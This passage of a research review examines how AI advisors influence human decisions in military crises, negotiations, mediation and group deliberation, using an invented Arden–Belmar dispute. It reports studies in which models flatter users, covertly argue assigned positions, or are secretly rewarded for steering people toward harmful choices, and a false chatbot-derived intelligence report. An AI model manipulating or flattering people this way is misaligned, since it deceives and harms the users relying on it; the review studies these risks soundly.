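Two crisis simulations suggest that the AI's role affects how people act. Christopher Whyte ran them with military and policy professionals, according to a summary by the VCU Wilder School. Participants had no AI, had AI as a decision-support tool, or were in a situation where the AI could make decisions itself. When the AI was in charge of several aspects of the crisis, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI.

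This hesitation looks like restraint and could easily be mistaken for the effect of a stability frame. Suppose an Arden general delays sending reinforcements because software now controls part of the artillery and nobody is sure what it will do. The general would have hesitated whether the AI described Belmar as frightened or as aggressive.

In survey experiments by Erik Lin-Greenberg, described in the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, US national-security practitioners made different crisis decisions depending on whether friendly or rival forces used AI. A study of framing would therefore need to tell every participant the same thing about who uses AI and what it controls.

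Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trust AI. In October 2023, each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI technologies that the US Army might use in a large war. Lushenko varied nine features of the technologies at random and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

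| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| The most civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

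Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. It made no detectable difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether adversaries such as China had also adopted it. The officers were cautious but not hostile. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but average trust was above the midpoint even for fully autonomous systems.

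Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, but they are only weakly connected to such decisions. The officers read about a technology that troops use in a war already under way, so the AI never advised anyone on whether to start or widen the war. They also learned the casualties in advance, which nobody can know when deciding whether to act on advice. And people can say they have little trust in a tool but still follow its recommendations when time is short.

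If the officers' greater trust in AI for gathering intelligence extends to intelligence summaries, they would encounter framing in a use of AI that worries them relatively little. Their caution about autonomous weapons might not make them any more critical of a paragraph about Belmar's motives.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN article that broke the story. Schuler writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified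 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the operation and stopped it. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment.

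This is evidence of reliance on a false claim, not of framing. If the ship had been carrying parts for a nuclear weapon, preparing to intercept it could have been reasonable. In a framing case, two advisors might both report accurately that the ship was carrying industrial pumps with civilian and nuclear uses. One might describe the shipment as a smuggling threat, and the other as a routine delivery that could lead to a clash with China if the ship were intercepted.

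The analyst in this incident knew that the claim came from a chatbot and may have shown automation bias, but the people who launched the aircraft had a report in the usual format, which apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. Officers who are wary of AI can't apply that caution to text they don't recognize as AI-written. The aircraft experiments can't show how people react when an AI's claim reaches them as a colleague's work, because participants always knew whether their advice came from an algorithm or a person.

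Even in a war where AI is widely used, errors may have other causes. Critics suspected AI after a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign who said people were responsible. Investigators later found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems didn't share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. To establish that an officer relied on AI, investigators need to trace what the officer read and what the officer would have done otherwise.

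### Why these results don't settle the framing question

The studies with military or policy participants varied who gives the advice, how well tested it is, or how much power the AI has.

| Study | Participants | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets, compared with civilians | AI or human advisor, testing, correctness | Changed answers |
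| Whyte | Military and policy professionals | No AI, AI as a tool, AI with authority | Behavior and uncertainty in a crisis |
| Lin-Greenberg | US national-security practitioners | AI use by friendly and rival forces | Crisis decisions |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Features and consequences of an AI technology | Stated trust |

A study of framing would keep all of these the same and change only the account of the conflict. It would also need a different measure of influence. Researchers can identify automation bias in the aircraft task because they know which aircraft are hostile and how often the advisor is wrong. Nobody knows how often claims about whether Belmar is frightened are wrong, so there is no clear point at which an official relies on them too much.

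The existing results support two opposite guesses. Officers who distrust AI might discount its description of an adversary along with its recommendations, which would make its framing less effective than the same words from a colleague. Or they might focus on checking the facts and the recommendation, and absorb the description without treating it as advice. Experiments without AI suggest that officials respond to wording, but don't show how much less they would respond if they knew a machine had written the text.

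The cadets' good judgment may not carry over either. They paid attention to how thoroughly an advisor had been tested, which is sensible when a developer can test it on thousands of aircraft with known identities. An Arden official judging an advisor's account of Belmar's intentions would have no comparable test result to consult.

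## Does AI help change how people negotiate, settle disputes and deliberate?

An officer can decide alone whether to follow advice on a strike, but a crisis between two governments usually ends only when both agree to something. In the valley, an AI could help them reach agreement in two ways. It could change how each government understands the conflict, for example by persuading Arden that Belmar advanced out of fear. Or it could find terms that both prefer while each still believes the worst of the other. Only the first involves frame adoption, but both end in an agreement, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting agreements.

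### A better deal between unchanged opponents

Suppose the two governments negotiate over whether Belmar's soldiers leave their post and whether Arden's guns move out of range. Each divides 100 points between the issues according to how much it cares. Arden gives 70 points to getting the soldiers out and 30 to keeping its guns in place. Belmar gives 70 to getting the guns moved and 30 to keeping its post.

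| Deal | Value to Arden | Value to Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Half the soldiers leave and half the guns move | ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50 | ½ × 30 + ½ × 70 = 50 |
| All the soldiers leave and all the guns move | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 |

Both governments prefer the second deal, and neither has to change its mind about why the soldiers came. They may still miss it, because revealing their priorities is risky. If Arden admits that it cares little about the guns, Belmar can treat their removal as settled and offer less on the post. So each side pretends that everything matters equally, and they compromise halfway on every issue.

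In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed a way around this, the post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach a deal. Each then tells a neutral third party in confidence what it really wants, and the third party proposes a replacement that takes effect only if both accept. Because the first deal stands otherwise, candour is much less risky than it was during the bargaining.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, used GPT-4.1 as the third party. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small-business owner wanted. In one group, the first agreement was final. In the other, after the first agreement, the model interviewed each side privately for three minutes and drafted a new one.

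Both sides accepted the draft in 65 of 75 pairs (87 percent). The draft kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements included any such terms. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the other group. Older negotiation software did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an improvable deal improved it. Such systems typically made the parties bargain with each other again.

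The 87 percent is weaker evidence of better deals than it looks. The researchers told participants that a bonus would depend on the full agreement, "including price and other terms", and that the two sides were not competing for it. A draft that kept the price and added sensible terms could hardly lower anyone's bonus, so people had little reason to refuse. The researchers did not score the agreements, so acceptance and satisfaction are the only signs of improvement. They also acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed or from the promise of a "win-win" offer, since the comparison group got neither. The AI group had read beforehand that the system would look for win-win improvements, so part of the result may be a framing effect.

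The model probably also introduced the topic of public recognition or promotion. The topic came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people whose position was clear enough to classify wanted recognition or promotion. If the model did introduce the topic, it didn't easily persuade people to care about it.

These results don't show that the negotiators came to see each other differently. People in the AI group thought the other side was slightly more satisfied, by 0.35 points, but they also knew that the other side had been offered a second deal. Nobody asked them about the other person's motives. Better deals are enough to explain the results.

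Whether an AI is neutral or works for one side could matter more than its vocabulary. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which models negotiating against people conceded on trades where a person would have held out. An advisor with that habit could leave Arden worse off even if Arden's official never adopted a stability frame. They also cite an experiment with more than 200 people, who preferred an AI advisor that left them in control but got better results when an AI negotiated for them.

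### Talking to an AI opponent

A conversation can also change what people expect from the other side. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in a laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. If both players cooperated, they got 30 points each, and if both defected, they got 17 each. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

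Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. When they could chat with it once before each game, they cooperated in 84 percent. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 percent.

The payoffs help explain why one conversation can do so much. Consider two simple plans. The first is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good, and the second is to defect from the start. Games last five rounds on average. Let p be the chance that the partner follows the first plan, and assume the partner otherwise follows the second. The expected totals are

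cooperate first: 150p + 68(1 − p)

always defect: 105p + 85(1 − p)

Cooperating first is better whenever p is above 17/62, or about 27 percent. A chat that raises a player's estimate of p from 20 to 40 percent therefore changes the best plan, even for someone who cares only about points. But in the one-round Community Game, a player who cared only about points always did better by defecting.

The participants' view of the game may have changed too, but this experiment can't show that it did. Their messages to the AI contained more reasoning about payoffs and credibility than their messages to other people. They may have worked out the game as they wrote, or people may explain themselves more fully to a chatbot.

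Talking also helps people cooperate with each other. In an experiment that Anwar and Georgalos used as their model, a chat before the game raised cooperation between humans by 53 percentage points. Still, people seemed less wary of the AI. When players could chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent cooperated with the AI unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those with a human partner. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but the researchers found no sign of it against the AI. These estimates are rough, because unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat look identical in games where nobody defects.

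This trust did people little harm because GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. A system negotiating on behalf of Belmar's ministry might not cooperate as reliably. People also carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection, so an opponent that defected would often have gone unpunished.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A stability frame presents coordination as good, but coordination can harm outsiders, as when rival firms coordinate to keep prices high. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested whether advice alone could lead to this kind of coordination. The advice came from a simple programmed algorithm that gave a number without an explanation, so it contained no frame.

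In the first experiment, 107 people set prices between 10 and 100 in groups of three, and only the cheapest seller in each group earned anything. The algorithm recommended prices of around 55, far above the competitive level of 10. People who got private recommendations set starting prices about 7 points higher than people without advice, a difference that is statistically significant only on a lenient one-sided test. They then learned to undercut each other, and prices fell.

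The collusive advice lasted longer in the second experiment, in which 129 people chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. The market price was 100 minus the total output of three firms, and each unit cost 1 to make. The table compares the competitive outcome with the one best for the firms. The last column gives the consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, calculated from the same price formula.

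| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 24.75 | 25.75 | 613 | 2,757 |
| Full collusion | 16.50 | 50.50 | 817 | 1,225 |

The firms gain about 613 points between them and the buyers lose about 1,531, which is two and a half times as much.

One group got advice biased towards lower output and wasn't told about the bias. Based on the fitted trends, their final output was about 21 units per firm, compared with about 25 for people who got unbiased private advice and 28 for people with no advice. They never reached full collusion, but they ended with higher profits than the other groups without communicating. People seem to keep following advice when it is profitable. In the pricing game, anyone who followed the advice lost to a cheaper seller.

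Rebholz and colleagues compare this with the case of RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords. The US Justice Department alleges that it helped them raise rents together.

If the governments of Arden and Belmar consulted the same model and it advised both to hold back, they might avoid a war without changing their views of each other. They might also settle on sharing the valley's water between themselves, leaving its farmers with none. Both outcomes would count as successful coordination in an account of the conflict that mentions only the two governments.

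### Who was in the right?

The clearest evidence that talking to an AI changes how people understand a conflict comes from studies of personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In these experiments, sycophancy meant endorsing what the user had done, whereas in the tests of mirroring it meant agreeing with the user's stated opinion on policy.

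The researchers first checked how common this is by testing 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows how people who got the sycophantic version differed from the others, in points on a seven-point scale.

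| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things and changing one's own behavior. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect when people have a history with the other person. The effects also appeared in participants' letters to the other person, in which 75 percent of those who had read or heard criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whom the AI had endorsed.

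Feeling in the right is a judgement about the conflict itself, so this is a change in understanding, not just a better offer. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the two versions gave opposite verdicts on what the user had done. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Similarly, an Arden official who asks whether sending the artillery was justified might get a reply that never mentions how it looked from Belmar.

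A warm, human-like reply and a neutral, machine-like one had about the same effect on people's judgement and on their willingness to repair the relationship. For research on stability frames, this suggests that a soothing style matters less than which side of the story the reply presents. People trusted the advisor more when they were told it was human, but telling them it was an AI didn't reliably weaken the effect.

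Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the gap of about one point in the live chats arose because flattery hardened people, criticism softened them, or both. If criticism caused most of the gap, a model that raises the other side's perspective could be a useful tool for reconciliation. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that AI advice tended to move people away from their first leanings.

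People preferred the sycophantic model, which made them less conciliatory. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment it had a stronger effect on people who saw their advisor as objective. Yarhi-Milo had the same worry about presidents.

### A model with a hidden aim

A model that deliberately steers people can have a larger effect. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people role-played a user with a problem, rated four possible responses to it, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The problems involved either purchases or emotional difficulties (low self-esteem, criticism at work and a conflict with a close friend). For the emotional difficulties, the best response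 was to deal with the problem actively and seek support, while the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

The researchers told one version of the model to help the user. They secretly promised points to a second version for steering the user towards a harmful option, and gave a third version the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Emotional cases | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
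|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Model with a hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Model with a hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics had no additional effect, so the goal mattered more than the technique. Few people noticed the manipulation. In their comments on the emotional cases, 8 to 10 percent of those who had talked to a manipulative model mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 2.5 percent in the helpful group, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

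These figures combine all three emotional problems, so they don't show how many people changed their minds about the quarrel with a friend. The problems were also hypothetical, and the models pushed a recommendation as well as a description. But the harmful options show why calm advice can be bad. A model could present withdrawing from a friend as a way to avoid a fight, and the friendship would then end quietly rather than be repaired.

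### AI as a mediator

A mediator works with two people who may both feel wronged. Most of the recent experiments with AI mediators use the same invented dispute. A buyer orders what they believe is a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey but receives a generic one. The seller insists the listing never promised a Bryant jersey, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) used recorded disputes to compare GPT-4 with untrained human mediators. Of 106 people shown a message from each without being told which was which, 71 preferred the model's. The researchers then had untrained people mediate 98 live disputes and checked afterwards when a model would have intervened. Among the mediators whose timing was most like the model's, 11 percent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent among the rest.

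That comparison doesn't show that the model's timing is better. The researchers' measure adds up the differences between human and model over the whole conversation, so the total can grow larger in a long, bitter argument than in a short, polite one. Short, polite arguments are probably easier to settle whoever mediates. The model also never spoke to the people in the dispute.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator in live disputes. Each of 164 people played a seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had a mediator based on GPT-5. The human and AI mediators got nearly the same instructions and could see what each side cared about.

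| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Turns at which the mediator proposed a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% | 7% |

The AI didn't clearly settle more disputes than the human mediators. Its settlement rate was 11 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 19 points. It did calm the sellers slightly. Another model rated the emotion in each message, and the negative share in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 afterwards, with no reliable fall in the other two groups. That model's ratings of anger agreed moderately with human judges' ratings (a correlation of 0.58), but its ratings of fear did not agree at all.

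The AI also seemed to help people find better terms when their priorities differed, as in the two-issue deal between Arden and Belmar. This result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Disputes that ended without agreement scored zero, so the result could reflect more agreements rather than better ones.

Most of this looks like deal-making. In one message, the AI suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. The proposal is attractive because it works whether or not the listing was misleading, so the seller can accept it and still think the buyer misread the listing.

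Hale and Gratch collected one measure that could reveal a change in priorities. Sellers divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and an apology, both before and after the dispute. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.58, so either many people's priorities changed or the measure is unreliable. The researchers report a single figure for everyone, but separate figures for each type of mediator would show whether the AI changed what people wanted as well as what they got.

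A mediator can reasonably set blame aside in a quarrel about a jersey, but doing so after a court has established who carried out a massacre would produce the false balance that Kryshtal tested for. The instructions in these experiments also listed escalation as a reason to step in, so the mediators' focus on calming disputes was part of the task and not evidence of a framing habit.

### Writing a statement for a whole group

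When a group deliberates, the agreement is usually a text, so wording matters more than it does in a sale or a refund. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the Habermas Machine, the best-known AI system for group deliberation. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 people in Britain took part in the research.

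*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how the research's online citizens' assembly worked. A group of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter.

1. Each person gave an opinion.
2. The system produced four candidate statements meant to capture what the group had in common.
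3. The participants ranked the candidates and wrote critiques.
4. The system used the opinions and critiques to write four revised statements.
5. The participants rated and ranked the revised statements, then chose between the winning revised statement and the winning original.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that the system contains two language models. One writes statements, and the other, a reward model, predicts how strongly people will endorse them. Together they search for wording likely to win broad agreement.

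What counts as broad agreement depends on how you combine people's ratings. Suppose five Arden officials each rate two statements about the valley from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Officials who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides should avoid further fighting and start talks | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Belmar should leave the post before any talks | 7, 7, 7, 2, 1 | 4.8 | 3 |

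The first statement wins on average rating, but the second wins a majority vote. A system that picks the highest average will tend to favor statements that nobody minds, and in a crisis those are often about restraint. The result could look like a model's habit of using a stability frame, even though it comes from the scoring rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's similar argument that training data, optimization targets and aggregation methods all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

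Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, a clear but modest advantage. Their views also changed, which matters more for the question of understanding. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided on an issue after the process than before it, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* adds that views converged more than in discussions without a mediator.

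This convergence goes further than what happened in the domain sale or the jersey dispute, where people may have accepted new terms without changing their minds, but it has several possible causes. People may have learned that others had good reasons, adopted the statement's description of the issue, or moved towards what looked like the group's position. To separate these causes, researchers could use the same opinions to write two statements that make the same proposal but frame the issue differently, and give each to a different group.

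The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because people who disagree with a draft have more to criticize. This would protect a lone hawk on a committee of doves against a bland consensus.

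Some critics object to making consensus the goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. On this view, a group that ends up disagreeing more sharply but for better reasons may have deliberated well. The objection is strongest in a crisis, because officials can all sign a statement about "reducing tensions" and mean opposite things by it.

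In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested ways for one person in a heated political exchange to rephrase their messages. As Yang and Nyarko summarize it, this improved the other person's experience of the conversation but changed nobody's views. Opinions did move in the Habermas Machine experiment, perhaps because the group worked on a statement about the issue itself and not just on tone, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

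People may be less willing to join a deliberation if AI helps to run it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany that found this reluctance, especially among those already sceptical of AI. Respondents were judging the idea and never saw a statement written by an AI.

Newer systems try to involve more people by asking less of each one. *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, because participants in an AI-mediated discussion must otherwise read, write and come back as it develops. The paper also describes an older alternative, Pol.is, in which people vote on short statements and software maps the groups that form. Pol.is shows where people disagree without writing one text for everybody.

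AI representatives could reach agreement faster, but they skip the step at which the Habermas Machine's participants seem to have changed their minds. If AI representatives of the people of Arden and Belmar agreed on a pullback, the citizens would have a compromise they had never argued over themselves. Unless they read how it was reached, they would have no new reason to think differently of each other.

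## Does the influence build up with repeated use?

Most experiments so far have measured the effect of a single text or conversation, soon afterwards. An Arden official who works on the valley might ask the same model about it every day for months. If each answer moved the official a little further, even the difference of a tenth of a point between GPT-4o's default histories and Wikipedia's could grow into a different view of Belmar, but if each shift faded before the next answer, the official's view would barely change.

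### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot platform much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly split 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them for each week with at least ten conversations.

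- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the topic fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

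| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (17 to 25) |
| Length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |

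The experiment lasted eight weeks, but participants had little exposure to the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered it. Only 44 percent had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person. The experiment is therefore a good test of how often a hidden instruction reaches people, but it provides only weak evidence about the effect of repeated exposure to the same message.

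Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Some of the rest may come from timing. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group had moved by 0.099 standard deviations. These people weren't a random sample, but the result is consistent with the effect fading.

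In an earlier test on the same platform, the effect also faded. A chatbot that argued that social media benefits mental health moved people by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06 in nine weeks. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

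Two other results seem to count against accumulation, though the second is weak evidence. Weekly surveys found no growth in the covert effect. People whose earlier conversations predicted more openings also didn't move further than those with the fewest predicted openings, even though they averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations compared with 0.78. But if every persuasive conversation added the same amount, the extra ones would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations (0.034 / 1.2 × 1.09), which is too small a difference to detect reliably in groups of this size.

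The valley dispute differs from basic income mainly in how much people would be exposed to the frame. An official assigned to the dispute would mostly ask about it, so a model with a framing habit could use its frame in most of their conversations instead of one in thirty. The frame would also shape the whole answer rather than appear in a passing remark. Officials may have no settled view of a new crisis, which should make them easier to influence. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no settled view of that either.

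Other differences suggest a smaller effect in a crisis. The chatbot in the experiment was told to persuade and nearly always argued against the user's view, whereas a framing habit is not an attempt to persuade and would often match what the user already believes. Officials also get information from cables, colleagues and events as they unfold. The effect in a crisis could therefore be larger than the 1-point result, but the 21-point result does not predict its size.

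Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. This is a reasonable objection to fears about deliberate campaigns, but a weaker one to concerns about framing habits, because there would be no campaign to discover.

### Bias that grows over hundreds of judgements

Influence builds up when people get many exposures in quick succession. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers amplified the bias and chose "sad" 65 percent of the time.

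Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the classifier's. Their initial answers were "sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4 percent in the last. Since they answered first, they couldn't have been copying the classifier's answer for each set, so they had picked up its general tendency. This is the closest parallel here to a user adopting a model's framing habit.

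People who saw other humans' answers showed no such growth. But those humans were less biased than the classifier, choosing "sad" about 55 percent of the time, so there was less bias to learn. Both the answers and the label mattered. When the researchers told participants that the human answers came from an AI, the share of "sad" answers grew from 49.0 to 54.6 percent. When they presented the classifier as a person, it grew from 50.5 to 55.3 percent.

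The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When it was trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, it classified every image as "sad", because the bias was the only pattern to learn. If officials' AI-assisted memos ended up in the training data of later models, a stability frame might grow stronger in a similar way. This is speculative, since the experiment used an image classifier and not a language model.

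Repeated use can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm improved their independent estimates about as much as working with a biased one distorted them, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An official who used a model that was usually right about Belmar could likewise become a better judge of Belmar.

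Related experiments support parts of this result, though none repeats the faces task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They carried its bias into later samples that they judged alone, though less so after a warning about AI error. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Stereotyped AI advice increased gender stereotyping in their first impressions, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Participants could see the advice as they answered, so this result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

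All of these tasks involve quick judgements about pictures. An official judging Belmar's motives has more time and more evidence, but never learns the correct answer after a judgement.

Repeated use may affect people's abilities as well as their opinions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed true and false information with a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot corrected false beliefs during the conversations, but when people judged items alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week. Dependence on the AI or fatigue could explain the decline. If dependence is the cause, an official might keep their old opinion of Belmar but get worse at working out an alternative without help.

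### How long a shift lasts

The effects of AI persuasion usually fade, but not completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, at a median of ten months. It compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people. By the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

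In some experiments on broader ways of thinking, the effects faded less. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One always reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. Like an advisor with a framing habit, each version applied the same way of thinking to every problem. Afterward, users of the rule-based version gave more weight to rules than users of the other version, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the gap was still 0.53 two weeks later. The gap in the weight they gave to consequences fell from 0.98 to 0.73 over the same period.

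But the researchers tested people on the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so participants may have remembered particular arguments. A principle also often determines the answer, so this experiment, too, doesn't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the recommendation.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that the dialogue's effect on people's willingness to admit they might be wrong had not faded after two weeks. A small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports a larger shift after two weeks than right after the conversation, but the comparison group's score also rose, so the gap between the groups grew only from 0.107 to 0.128 on the study's index.

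Studies of news framing give mixed evidence on whether repetition strengthens a frame's effect. In *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, Lecheler, Keer and colleagues showed people the same frame several times over two weeks. According to a summary in Communication Currents, the frame still affected their opinions four weeks after the last article, whereas the effect of a single article had disappeared by six weeks. But *What a difference a day makes?* (2013), a larger experiment with 1,324 people, found that repetition didn't consistently strengthen the effect. It sometimes did when the gap between exposures was short. When people saw competing frames, the latest one had the most influence. An official who reads a deterrence memo on the way to a meeting may therefore be influenced more by that memo than by a month of calmer briefings.

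### What makes the first shift large

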